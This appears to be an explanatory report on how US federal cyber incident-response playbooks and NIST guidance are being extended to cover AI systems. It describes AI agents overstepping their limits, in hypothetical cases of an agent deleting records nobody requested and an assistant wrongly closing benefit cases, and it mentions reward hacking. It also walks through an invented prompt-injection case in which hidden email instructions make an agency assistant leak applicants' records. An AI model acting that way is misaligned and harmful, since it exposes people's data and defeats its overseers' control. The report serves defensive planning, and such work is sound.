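# AI incident response in US federal cybersecurity playbooks

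## Federal incident-response playbooks and CISA's AI guidance before July 2025

US federal agencies respond to cyber incidents under standing plans, standards and procedures, known as incident-response doctrine, that specify who investigates, who must report to whom, and who decides that an incident is over. Most of this doctrine was written before AI systems spread through government. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended adding AI to it and named one set of documents for revision, the incident and vulnerability response playbooks of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

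CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, leads cyber defence for the federal civilian agencies, meaning all executive-branch agencies except the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, writes the technical guides that agencies base their security programmes on, but does not handle attacks on them. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) oversees agency security policy. Under federal law, the Secretary of Homeland Security, working largely through CISA, can issue binding directives to civilian agencies, set their incident-reporting requirements, and hunt for threats on their networks with or without advance notice.

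Section 3552 of the same part of the US Code, *Title 44—Public Printing and Documents*, defines an incident as any event that, "without lawful authority", endangers or is about to endanger information or an information system by threatening its confidentiality, integrity or availability. Breaking the law or an organisation's security policies, security procedures or acceptable use policies also counts, as does an imminent threat of doing so. Integrity here means protection from improper modification or destruction, and availability means timely and reliable access. The definition does not require an attacker, so an employee who accidentally breaks an acceptable use policy has caused an incident, and a faulty program that exposes confidential records may well have done so too.

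### The 2021 response playbooks

CISA wrote the playbooks under Executive Order 14028, which President Biden signed on 12 May 2021. ITPro's *CISA unveils government cyber security response playbooks* traces the order to a series of breaches, including the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders reached federal networks through tampered software updates, and the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline. According to the order, response procedures varied from agency to agency, which made it hard to analyse incidents across the government. Biden gave CISA 120 days to write a standard set. Agencies could keep their own procedures only if they showed OMB and the president's national security adviser that these met or exceeded the standard. CISA also had to review and update the playbook every year.

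CISA released one playbook for incidents and another for vulnerabilities on 16 November 2021, about two months after the deadline, and announced them in *New Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021). The playbooks cover civilian agencies' systems, including those that contractors run for the agencies, but not classified information or national security systems.

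The incident playbook's trigger determines which AI failures it covers. The incident procedures in CISA's *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021) apply only when there is "confirmed malicious cyber activity" and a major incident "has been declared or not yet been reasonably ruled out". OMB defines a major incident as one likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety. A breach of personal information can also qualify, and agencies must make a formal determination when it affects 100,000 people or more. CISA excludes clicks on phishing emails that lead to no compromise, common malware on a single machine, lost hardware, and incidents that responders believe result from "unintentional behavior only".

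The detailed procedure is for attacks that are serious or might turn out to be, a much narrower class than the legal definition of an incident. An agency must still report every incident to CISA, whatever its severity.

The procedure follows the phases of an older NIST guide. In the preparation phase, agencies work mostly on their own. They write a response plan that names a coordination lead, arrange for extra staff, collect logs centrally, and record normal network activity so they can spot departures from it. They also monitor alerts from two CISA programmes, the EINSTEIN intrusion detection system and Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation. Because an intruder may be watching the defenders, CISA advises responders to notify users of compromised machines by phone rather than email and not to submit malware samples to public analysis services.

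Detection and analysis begins with declaring the incident, which means reporting it to CISA and alerting the agency's IT leadership. Formally declaring a major incident is a separate step. The agency must notify CISA within one hour of determining that an incident has occurred, and CISA then has one hour to reply with a tracking number and a risk rating from its National Cyber Incident Scoring System. Responders preserve evidence, build a timeline, and compare their findings with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, to learn how the adversary got in, how it keeps its access, whether it has moved between machines, and whether it has taken data. Analysis is complete once they have verified the incident, established its scope and impact, identified the means of persistent access, and formed a hypothesis of how the attack unfolded. An agency that needs help can activate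 a standing authorisation on file with CISA, which may send a threat-hunting team if one is available. Private firms can supplement CISA's help but do not replace it.

Containment means removing the adversary's access. Responders isolate affected systems, block traffic, revoke privileges and change administrators' passwords and keys. CISA acknowledges that acting before finding every foothold may tip off the attacker, but waiting lets the attack continue. Agencies should coordinate containment closely with CISA during major incidents, and those with mature security teams may steer the intruder into a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where they can observe the intruder's activity.

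During eradication and recovery, the agency wipes and rebuilds affected systems, often from trusted "gold" copies, installs patches, resets passwords and tests everything before reconnecting it. If the adversary reappears, responders return to technical analysis. After recovery, they hold a "hotwash", a review of what went well and badly, and send CISA an update within seven days of resolution unless CISA directs otherwise.

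The agency cannot close the case by itself. It submits a completed checklist and a final report, and CISA decides whether the response was adequate. CISA may close the ticket, or it may first ask for more logs, recommend outside help, or require further action. This review power is probably the largest change from before, when each agency followed its own procedures.

CISA handles asset response, the federal plans' term for protecting systems and limiting damage. The Justice Department, through the FBI and a joint task force, leads threat response, which means investigating and pursuing the attacker. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support. For a significant incident, CISA or the FBI can recommend setting up a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, which brings together the agencies and affected companies.

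The 2021 text does not mention AI. Much of it would still be useful in an attack on an AI system, which runs on servers and has accounts and network connections like any other system. However, CISA's sample table of evidence lists firewall, email, authentication and host logs and omits the prompts a model received and the outputs it produced, though CISA cautions that the table is incomplete. Restoring a trusted copy also helps less when an attacker tampered with a model's training data, because the copy may carry the same flaw. The steps are of little use when there is no intruder, because there is no access to remove or foothold to find.

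The vulnerability playbook is shorter and covers weaknesses that adversaries are already exploiting "in the wild". CISA says in a press release, *Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks*, that it builds on Binding Operational Directive 22-01, the agency's standing order on known exploited vulnerabilities. Agencies first identify these weaknesses from CISA's notices, outside threat feeds and their own monitoring. They then classify each of their systems as not affected, susceptible or compromised. They follow the incident playbook for compromised systems and usually patch susceptible ones. If no patch exists or they cannot apply it promptly, they can disable a service, restrict access or step up monitoring. They also report the status of their systems to CISA.

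The definitions here fit AI better. A vulnerability is any attribute of hardware, software, process or procedure that could help defeat a security control, which includes a chatbot's tendency to obey instructions hidden in a document. That kind of weakness is harder to fix, because developers often cannot remove it with a single patch. Agencies would probably have to rely on the interim measures for longer than CISA seems to have expected.

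### NIST's guide and the national plan

In April 2025 NIST replaced the guide whose phases the incident playbook follows, Revision 2 of Special Publication 800-61. That revision dated from August 2012 and described a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. In Revision 3, a full rewrite titled *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) explain that in 2012 incidents were relatively rare and a separate team could usually handle one in a day or two. Incidents are now frequent, recovery can take weeks or months, and organisations should often share lessons as soon as they learn them instead of waiting for a final review.

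The new version therefore spreads incident response across the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general scheme for managing security risk. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the response. Lessons from any function feed back into all six. Most of the document is a long table that rates each desired outcome as high, medium or low priority for incident response and gives recommendations for some. AI appears in one recommendation, which lists it with privacy, safety and reputation among the other risks that should inform decisions during an incident.

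Nelson and colleagues also stopped describing how to carry out a response, because the details change so often, and differ so much between technologies, that they no longer considered it feasible to keep them in one static publication. They refer readers to CISA's playbooks for examples of concrete steps. CISA's incident-response playbook takes its structure from a guide that NIST has withdrawn, but agencies can still use that structure because NIST maps the old phases onto the new functions and lets organisations use whichever model suits them. Since the new NIST guide relies on the playbook for procedural detail, anyone looking for step-by-step federal instructions on AI incidents would look first to CISA.

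The National Cyber Incident Response Plan, which dates from 2016, sits above both. It covers attacks whose consequences reach well beyond government, while the playbooks deal with a single agency's systems. The American Hospital Association's *CISA seeks comments on updated National Cyber Incident Response Plan* describes the plan's purpose as coordinating federal, state, local, tribal and territorial governments and the private sector in managing high-profile cyberattacks. The plan divides lead roles among CISA, the FBI and the intelligence community. CISA sought comments on a draft update in the winter of 2024 to 2025.

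### CISA's first AI guidance, 2023 and 2024

CISA's work on AI began separately from its incident-response playbooks. The agency published its first *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence* (CISA, 2023) in November 2023, two weeks after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, quoted CISA's pledge to "assess possible cyber-related risks to the use of AI" and to advise critical infrastructure sectors on them. The roadmap aimed to use AI for cyber defence, protect AI systems from attack, and deter the malicious use of AI against infrastructure. Its five lines of effort covered CISA's own use of AI, the security of AI systems, threats to infrastructure, work with partners, and staff expertise.

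CISA writes on its web page *Artificial Intelligence* that AI might differ from traditional software, but "fundamental security practices still apply". If that is right, existing doctrine needs additions rather than a replacement. This position is sensible for attacks on AI systems but less useful for failures that are not security failures. President Trump revoked the order underlying CISA's AI roadmap in January 2025, and by April the agency's copy of the roadmap was marked "ARCHIVE".

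Later in November 2023, CISA and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre issued joint guidelines on developing AI systems securely. The guidelines are mainly for providers of AI systems and apply to all types of AI, not only the most advanced models (CISA, 2023). They cover design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. Under deployment, providers should develop incident management procedures and train their responders, according to ASIS International's *U.S., UK Release Guidelines to Ensure Security Is Baked into Artificial Intelligence*. In April 2024, CISA joined the National Security Agency, the FBI and foreign partners in issuing guidance for organisations that deploy AI systems built by someone else. These publications are for people who build and run AI, and do not give federal agencies ordered steps for responding to an incident.

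In June and September 2024, CISA held two tabletop exercises in which participants talked through simulated AI security incidents. It ran them with the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), its partnership with companies, other federal agencies and foreign governments. In *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, CISA says it wanted to capture information "beyond conventional cybersecurity incidents": what partners could usefully share, how government and industry should contact one another, and where they could work together. It planned to put the lessons into a playbook.

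### The JCDC AI playbook of January 2025

CISA published the *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* on 14 January 2025. The 33-page document concerns information sharing and, unlike the 2021 playbooks, has no mandatory checklist for civilian agencies to close a case with CISA. CISA describes its processes as voluntary and useful "if adopted", and urges JCDC partners to build them into their own response procedures. According to a CISA press release, the intended readers include AI providers, developers and adopters.

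Its definition of an AI cybersecurity incident, which NIST later adopted as a working definition, adapts the one in federal law. An incident is an occurrence that jeopardises, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of "any other system enabled and/or created by the AI system", or of information stored on any of them. Including connected systems is useful because an attacker who takes control of an AI agent may do most of the damage in the databases and mail accounts the agent can reach. However, the definition omits the legal clause on violations of law, security policy and acceptable use. If an AI system breaks an agency's rules without threatening security, that is therefore not an AI incident under this definition, though it may be an incident under federal law.

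*CISA Guidebook Enables Cybersecurity Collaboration in AI Community* (Smith, 2025) lists the main items on the checklist for partners' reports as a description of the incident or vulnerability, how the partner detected it, and which AI systems and users it affects. The partner can email JCDC or use CISA's web form, which provides an encrypted channel. According to a chart in the fact sheet to CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025), CISA staff then triage the submission, analyse it and enrich it with other information. As needed, they may publish a product based on it, share it more widely, or bring partners together for technical exchanges. Unlike the 2021 procedure, this process leads to warnings for others, and CISA does not certify that the victim has fixed the problem.

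Because companies have reason to hesitate before telling the government about weaknesses in their products, the playbook also sets out legal protections, mainly from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The act protects companies from lawsuits and exempts them from antitrust law when they share cyber threat indicators or defensive measures in the way it prescribes. Sharing does not waive legal privilege, and the government must withhold the material from public-records requests. Companies must remove personal information that is not directly related to the threat. These protections suit reports of attacks, but a developer reporting a model malfunction that involved no threat would have a weaker claim to them. The act was also due to expire at the end of September 2025.

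About 150 AI specialists from government and industry contributed to the playbook, according to Smith. CISA's director, Jen Easterly, promised that the agency would update it regularly. She left office six days after its release, when the administration changed.

CISA's last AI publication before the Action Plan was a guide to AI data security, issued in May 2025 with the National Security Agency, the FBI and foreign partners. It recommends measures such as digital signatures and records of where data came from, and covers three risks: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift. Drift, which can happen without an attacker, occurs when the data a model receives in use gradually diverge from its training data, making its results worse. CISA had therefore published advice on preventing a kind of AI failure that its incident playbook did not cover.

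### AI failures and the existing definitions

Four hypothetical cases show how the legal definition, the 2021 trigger and the JCDC definition diverge. None of the answers is an official ruling.

| Case | Incident under federal law | 2021 incident playbook | JCDC definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker hides instructions in a document, and an agency's AI assistant leaks case files | Yes | Yes, unless the agency can rule out a major incident | Yes |
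| An employee pastes restricted data into a public chatbot, against policy | Yes, as a policy violation | No, because there is no malicious activity | Doubtful, because nobody has compromised the AI system |
| An AI agent with valid credentials deletes records that nobody asked it to delete | Probably | No, because there is no malicious activity | Depends on the meaning of "without lawful authority" |
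| A model deteriorates through data drift and rejects valid benefit claims | Probably not | No | Probably not |

An agency would probably have to report the deleted records to CISA within an hour, and would receive a tracking number and a risk rating. Unless it suspected an attacker, it would have no standard procedure to follow after that, even if the loss were serious enough to count as a major incident. It might well suspect an attacker in the first hours, since an AI agent misbehaving on its own can look much like one under someone else's control. The trigger for the standard procedure requires "confirmed" malicious activity, and CISA gives no test for telling the two apart.

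By the middle of 2025, CISA had published advice on building, deploying and supplying data to AI systems, and a voluntary method for sharing reports of attacks on them. The procedures that civilian agencies must use included none of this, despite the instruction to update them every year. The copy of CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021) on its website in early 2023 and the copy it posted in August 2024 have different titles and sharing labels, but both give the publication date as November 2021.

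## What the July 2025 AI Action Plan asked agencies to do

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* (2025) counts more than 90 policy goals in it, under innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The plan covers incident response in about half a page at the end of the infrastructure chapter, under the title "Promote Mature Federal Capacity for AI Incident Response".

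*America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025) says that because AI is spreading, the government should plan ahead to limit the damage to critical services and infrastructure "if systems fail". It calls for writing AI response actions into existing doctrine and best practices for the public and private sectors. On its face, "if systems fail" covers malfunctions as well as hacks, but the recommended actions are narrower and mostly use the vocabulary of cybersecurity.

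| Recommended action | Lead | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| Include AI in the standards, response frameworks, best practices and technical capabilities of incident response teams | NIST, including its AI centre | "partner" with the AI and cybersecurity industries to "ensure" |
| Add AI to CISA's response playbooks, with new consultation requirements | None named | "modify"; agencies "should update" their own |
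| Share information about AI vulnerabilities | Defense Department, Department of Homeland Security, Office of the Director of National Intelligence | "encourage" |

### What each action involves

NIST's task is the vaguest. The AI centre involved is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, which evaluates AI models and works on standards with industry. The plan's only example of a technical capability is "fly-away kits", which it does not define. Responders generally use the term for portable equipment, such as laptops with forensic software, storage drives and network monitors, that a team can carry to a victim's site and use without relying on the compromised network. A kit for AI incidents would presumably add tools for copying a model's settings, extracting its records of prompts and outputs, and running it in isolation. NIST could specify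 such a kit, but CISA or private response firms would have to buy it and train people to use it.

The playbook revision is more concrete. The White House recommends that the playbooks "incorporate considerations for AI systems" and require each agency's chief information security officer to consult the following:

- the chief AI officer, who is responsible for the agency's use of AI
- the senior agency official for privacy
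- CAISI
- other agency officials "as appropriate"

Agencies should then update their "subordinate playbooks" (their internal procedures) to match. CISA is the obvious body to revise the federal playbooks, since it wrote them and must already review them every year, but the White House does not assign it the job.

Agencies already consult some of the officials on the list. Under the OMB rules that CISA cites, an agency's chief information officer, its security chief and the owners of the affected system help judge whether an incident is major, as does the privacy official if personal data is involved. Consulting the chief AI officer and CAISI would be new.

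Early coverage differed on when the consultation would happen. *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes security chiefs working with AI officials to draft the updates. CyberScoop's *Trump AI plan pushes critical infrastructure to use AI for cyber defense* (2025) describes chief AI officers joining discussions of active incidents. The second reading fits the text better, because the White House puts the requirement inside the playbooks, and a duty in a response playbook would normally apply during a response. But the wording does not specify whether the consultation should come before the agency reports to CISA, before it shuts anything down, or later. Because an agency has only one hour to make that first report, CISA would need to settle the timing.

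The recommendation on vulnerability sharing relies on an order already in force, which President Trump had signed about seven weeks earlier, on 6 June. The White House's *Executive Order 14306* (2025) required the secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence to bring AI software vulnerabilities and compromises into their agencies' existing vulnerability management by 1 November 2025. That included incident tracking, response and reporting, as well as sharing indicators of compromise, the technical traces by which defenders recognise an attack. CISA is part of the Department of Homeland Security, so it probably already had a deadline for including AI compromises in this work when the Action Plan appeared. The order does not mention the response playbooks, however, and a department could comply without changing them.

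### Deadlines, money and legal force

The incident-response passage has no deadline, budget or penalty for inaction. The White House describes the plan's contents as "policy recommendations" for "near-term execution". AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a research archive of AI policy documents, lists the plan as "enacted", which is misleading if it suggests a law. Cybersecurity Dive more accurately writes that the plan "encourages" CISA to update its playbooks.

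Civilian agencies must follow CISA's playbooks or an equivalent, so new AI steps would bind them once CISA published the revision. The practical effect of the Action Plan's recommendation depends almost entirely on CISA finishing that work. Executive Order 14306 is firmer than the recommendation, but it is subject to available appropriations, and nobody can enforce it in court against the government.

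### The JCDC AI playbook is a different document

The Action Plan calls for revising procedures that civilian agencies must follow, and the revision would add requirements for named officials. The JCDC AI playbook, which CISA published six months earlier, is a separate, voluntary guide for companies, agencies and foreign governments that want to exchange information with CISA. CISA states in it that it does not "create policies, impose requirements, mandate actions" or override existing obligations.

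The JCDC playbook helps a partner decide what to tell others about an attack on an AI system, while the response playbooks cover what an agency does on its own network. An agency that copied the JCDC checklist into its procedures would send CISA better reports, but its staff would still have no instructions on whether to switch the AI system off. The two efforts overlap on vulnerability sharing, where the White House uses the verb "encourage", which is about as weak as CISA's wording.

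CISA could reuse some of the JCDC playbook in a revision, particularly its definition of an AI cybersecurity incident and its list of facts to report. It could not reuse much for non-security failures, because CISA places AI fairness and ethics outside the playbook's scope.

### An illustration: the assistant that leaked records

In an invented case, a benefits agency gives its staff an AI assistant that reads incoming email, searches case files, and drafts and sends replies. An attacker sends an email with instructions, invisible to human readers, to find applicants' records and send them to an outside address. The assistant follows them. Two days later, an employee notices a strange message in the sent folder.

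Once responders find the hidden text, they have found malicious activity. CISA's *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021) gives data theft as one example of when to use the procedure. The agency must also treat the event as potentially major until it can rule that out, so the playbook applies and the agency starts the checklist.

During preparation, the agency should have established a baseline of normal activity. CISA describes a baseline for systems and networks, but the network traffic here looks ordinary because the assistant used its own account to search files and send mail, as it does all day. Responders would also need to know which files the assistant normally opens, which tools it can use, and how often it writes to outside addresses. CISA tells agencies to keep application and cloud logs, and a careful agency might interpret that to include the assistant's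 activity, but a less careful one might have no record of it.

Preserving evidence is a more serious problem. CISA advises responders to capture images of a machine's memory and disk. If a vendor hosts the model, those images will miss most of the relevant evidence: the full prompt the model received, the documents it retrieved, the actions it took, its standing instructions, and the exact version that was running. Investigators may be unable to reconstruct the event later, because a vendor may replace a version without much notice and the same prompt can produce a different output the second time. CISA notes that contractors providing information technology must preserve data relevant to an incident. The affected agency can therefore probably demand the records, but the checklist doesn't specify which ones to request.

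Technical analysis ends when responders have identified, among other things, how the adversary keeps its access. This adversary may have no persistent access in the usual sense, such as malware or a stolen password. The nearest equivalent is the email itself, which is still in the mailbox, may also be in a search index or the assistant's stored memory, and could trigger the same behaviour again.

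Most of CISA's containment steps remove an intruder from a network. Changing administrators' passwords would not help here, but revoking the assistant's account credentials, which CISA also lists, would stop the leak. An agency lacks an intermediate option, such as letting the assistant read but not send, and a rule on who may disable a tool that thousands of employees rely on. It also has no instruction to search other mailboxes for the same hidden text before turning the assistant back on.

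Rebuilding the system from a trusted copy would restore an assistant with the same weakness. CISA suggests imitating the attacker's techniques to verify that the countermeasures work, so the agency could test the assistant by sending it hidden instructions. But CISA only asks agencies to "consider" this step, and its closing checklist has no question about whether the AI system still follows hidden instructions.

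The agency must notify CISA and its own IT leadership, report to law enforcement as appropriate, and involve its privacy official in assessing the breach. The Action Plan's consultation list would help most in deciding whom to contact. A chief AI officer should know which other offices use the assistant and what data it can access. CAISI might know whether the attack works on other models that agencies have bought, although it evaluates AI and has no emergency-response role like CISA's. The list omits the model's vendor, which may be the only party able to explain or change the model's behaviour, though CISA already tells agencies to coordinate with outside service providers.

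#### The same assistant without an attacker

In a version of this scenario without a malicious email, the assistant misreads a new form and closes several thousand valid benefit cases, and families lose payments.

The incident playbook does not apply, however great the harm, because there is no malicious activity. CISA probably had careless people in mind when it excluded unintentional behaviour, but a misreading by software fits the exclusion at least as well. The assistant's permissions probably determine whether the closures count as an incident under federal law. If it had no authority to close cases, it altered government records improperly rather than just making bad decisions.

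The agency would need to stop the assistant, find every case it closed, restore payments and inform the people affected. CISA mentions recreating or correcting information during recovery but gives no method for reversing decisions.

The White House's stated reason, that systems may fail, covers the families in the benefits case, but its instruction to add "considerations for AI systems" may not. CISA could carry out that instruction faithfully by adding prompt logs and assistant permissions to the existing phases, which would improve the response to the malicious email but not to the benefits case. Covering the benefits case would require changing the trigger or writing a separate procedure. There is a reasonable argument against doing this in CISA's playbooks, since benefits officials know far more than network defenders about correcting a wrongful closure. Because the agency may not know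 at first which case it has, a sensible compromise would be a common set of opening steps for any serious AI failure, such as preserving the records and limiting the assistant's permissions. Responders would then hand the case to programme staff once they had ruled out an attacker.

### Reception

Supporters liked that the recommendation put the work on government. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, a commentary for the Institute for Law and AI, called incident-response preparation an effective way to increase resilience "without directly burdening innovation". This is true of the playbook revision, whose duties fall on agencies. It would be less true if CISA later required vendors to keep detailed prompt records for federal customers, though that would be a contract condition, not a general regulation. Bullock added that the plan's value would depend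 on how agencies carried it out.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, interpreted the playbook recommendation much as it is written. In its reading, the update would require security chiefs to coordinate with AI and privacy officials, and agencies would be expected to revise their own procedures. It, too, thought success would depend mainly on implementation.

The most detailed response was *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). They called extending the playbooks to AI "a smart move" but listed what was missing, including a working definition of an AI incident that separates attacks on AI systems, attacks carried out using AI, and failures or misuse that create cascading risks to critical infrastructure or national security. This goes beyond the JCDC definition,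 but it might still leave out the wrongly closed benefit cases, which are serious for the families but unlikely to threaten national security.

Egan and colleagues also wrote, mistakenly, that the plan directs the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director to update the playbooks. The White House names those bodies for a different task, a proposed centre for sharing information about AI threats, and names nobody to update the playbooks.

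Their main procedural recommendation was to involve AI companies and computing providers in the drafting. They reasoned that these firms would often be the first to detect an incident and that CAISI was still building its capacity. But companies may have an interest in a narrow definition of what they must report. The government should probably use their technical knowledge for evidence and containment but set the definitions and reporting thresholds itself.

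Egan and colleagues also recommended regular exercises, led by CISA with outside experts, and a permanent AI Security Review Board to investigate serious incidents and publish its findings. They modeled it on the Cyber Safety Review Board, which completed only three major investigations and depended on companies' voluntary cooperation before the Trump administration dismissed its members in early 2025. The new board would have full-time members and the power to subpoena evidence. This proposal fits poorly with the administration's commitment to light regulation, and it would give companies liability protection in return.

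The most practical objection was about money. CyberScoop pointed out that the plan "proposes no new spending" for using AI to defend critical infrastructure, and the objection applies equally to incident response. Amending the playbooks costs little, and CISA already has a duty to review them annually, but that does not settle how to fund fly-away kits, better logging, staff training or a CAISI that agencies can consult during an emergency. Egan and colleagues estimated that a properly equipped CAISI would need 100 staff, ten of them cyber experts, and $59.2 million; Congress had designated up to $10 million for its predecessor in fiscal year 2024. They also warned that many of the plan's initiatives needed new authorities and dedicated resources.

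Two critics quoted by CyberScoop had wider complaints. Daniel Bardenstein, a former CISA official, asked why the plan had no "dedicated pillar for security and trust". A fair reply, found in R Street's analysis, is that the White House put cybersecurity measures into all three chapters. Still, a measure without a named lead is easier to forget when the measures are scattered. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology welcomed the attention to AI security but thought the plan largely failed to address how AI could harm people. A defender could point to the incident-response passage, which covers keeping critical services running when systems fail. That defence applies to people harmed by an ordinary malfunction only if the revised playbooks, or some other procedure, apply when there is no attacker.

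## NIST's work on AI incident response, 2025 to 2026

NIST publicly began its part of the Action Plan on 14 May 2026, almost ten months after the White House issued the plan, with a one-day workshop on AI incident management. In the invitation, NIST wrote that the event would inform its implementation of the plan, "including updates to existing guidelines and the development of new recommendations". It invited AI developers, service providers, incident responders, infrastructure operators, academics and government staff. More than 400 people took part, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the bulletin that later announced the workshop's report. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which replaced "AI" in federal documents of autumn 2026. CAISI accordingly became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

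### Attacks on AI and harm from AI

The opening presentation, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), quoted NIST's assignment from the plan and proposed two categories of incident. Raunak works in NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and Cihon at the AI centre.

NIST defines an AI cybersecurity incident as an attack on an AI system, a definition it took from the JCDC AI playbook. Examples include hidden instructions in a model's input, model theft, poisoned training data, tampering through a supplier, and attacks on the cloud servers that run the model.

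An AI-induced incident is one in which "the development, use, or malfunction of an AI system caused harm" without a breach of the system's own security. Raunak and Cihon's examples of misuse include a criminal who uses a model for help with a bioweapon and a state that runs hacking operations through many accounts at one AI provider. Their examples of malfunctions include invented facts, sycophantic answers that encourage a user's delusions or self-harm, failures in critical infrastructure, and reward hacking, in which a system satisfies its stated objective in a way nobody wanted. Harm must already have occurred, so a dangerous malfunction that an operator catches before it causes harm doesn't count, whereas imminent danger is enough for a cybersecurity incident.

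Sean McGregor, who runs the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, argued that misuse becomes a security matter once a model has guardrails. In McGregor's view, it is a security incident when a hosted model answers a request it should have refused. This view casts doubt on the boundary between the categories, because the bioweapon example would belong with the attacks whenever the user had to trick the model. The legal definition of an incident supports McGregor more than the JCDC definition does, because only the legal one includes violations of acceptable use policies.

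McGregor also separates accidents from misuse, whereas NIST groups them. Separating them seems better for responders, because a developer can close a misuser's accounts and call the police, but after a malfunction it has to repair or withdraw the system. In-Q-Tel (2026), which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, distinguishes intentional incidents (backdoors and data poisoning) from unintentional ones (data drift, discrimination and unauthorised decisions).

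NIST plans a workstream for each of its own categories. For attacks on AI, it will update its existing cybersecurity incident response practices. For misuse and malfunction, it will write recommendations on incidents that cause harm, "particularly to national security and public safety". The second workstream is probably harder, since NIST has no equivalent of SP 800-61 to start from. Its focus may also exclude many incidents, such as the wrongly closed benefit cases. These meet the working definition, but lost payments are not a national security problem and only arguably a public safety one.

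### What AI would change in SP 800-61

Alex Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, considered how much of this belongs in NIST's incident response guide. Nelson, who co-wrote Revision 3, described three roles AI can play in an incident. It can be the victim. It can deceive, by writing an attacker's phishing emails or by acting as a defender's decoy. It can also be a force multiplier, by running an attacker's campaign autonomously or by helping a defender spot intruders.

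NIST's working definition covers AI as victim but not AI as deceiver. It would presumably also exclude an autonomous attack on an ordinary network, because the attacker has compromised the network rather than the AI. The definition therefore leaves out much of what worries network defenders. Nelson was cautious because the guide is for every organisation's response team and does not presume that defenders use AI. Nelson also asked which actual incidents would justify new guidance, and pointed to NIST's separate profile on AI and cybersecurity, part of which covers thwarting attackers who use AI.

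The industry speakers mostly accepted the existing response cycle and were specific about where it fails. According to the abstracts in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity rejected both the idea that current plans already cover AI and the idea that responders must start again. Lambros saw one weakness in each phase:

- Signs of an attack may appear in the model's reasoning, where ordinary monitoring does not look.
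- Containment has to limit what an agent has authority to do, not just which part of the network it can reach.
- Recovery must produce evidence for the people who oversee the system, as well as repaired software.
- Investigators cannot reproduce what the model did unless someone captured the necessary details before the incident.

Robert Saul, who heads the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers respond to incidents, said that during containment, responders may have to stop an agent halfway through a task, return to an earlier version of the model, or cut off the document collection it searches while other systems still depend on it. The engineers who know the model's history may never have taken part in an incident response, so Saul wanted them to join exercises beforehand. His talk followed the older, four-phase version of SP 800-61, as CISA's incident playbook does, so his advice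 would fit into the playbook more easily than into NIST's current guide.

James Perry, who leads incident response at the security company CrowdStrike, was less comfortable with existing methods because AI infrastructure is "ephemeral, often unlogged" and complicated. A contractor with a duty to preserve data cannot preserve prompts that nobody recorded. CrowdStrike presented a draft framework for investigating attacks on hosted models, models that organisations run themselves, and agents.

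The workshop also covered guidance from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The institute's *AI-IRS* argues that frameworks such as SP 800-61 do not adequately deal with decisions whose reasons nobody can observe or with abnormal behaviour that nobody can control. An organisation that cannot tell how far an incident has spread may shut down much more than it needs to. The institute proposes assessing AI systems for observability and controllability. A federal agency would have to make these conditions of purchase, since responders cannot add them during an emergency.

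### Sharing, reporting and documenting incidents

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry-supported nonprofit that works on the safety and security of advanced AI, was concerned that people use three terms interchangeably. FMF's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) defines information sharing as a continuous exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society for learning and prevention. Incident reporting is formally notifying an authority within a set time after a qualifying incident, and the information usually travels one way. Incident response is containing, mitigating and recovering from a particular incident in real time.

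FMF's most useful warning is that a duty to report incidents does not enable anyone to respond to them. An agency could meet CISA's one-hour reporting deadline and still not know how to stop the AI agent.

FMF also advised against information-sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting duties and against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. Both concerns are reasonable, but the developers that support FMF would have to do the reporting. A short deadline can still leave time for analysis if the first notice can be brief and the details can follow.

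In *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026), Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute called for more compulsory documentation of AI incidents. Turri said that existing records rely on second-hand accounts and contain too little about the systems involved. AI incidents are hard to document in any case, because failures depend heavily on where and how people use a system, a data update or retraining can introduce a fault long before anyone notices, and observed behaviour often does not reveal the cause.

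Turri compared this with two older fields, aviation and cybersecurity. Aviation reports cover the whole journey, from loading to disembarkation, and staff can submit them anonymously. Cybersecurity has standard vocabularies and a unique identifier for each publicly known vulnerability. Turri used these examples to propose a mandatory federal repository whose reports officials could investigate, an anonymous channel for engineers and whistleblowers, and a register of AI systems set up before any incident occurs.

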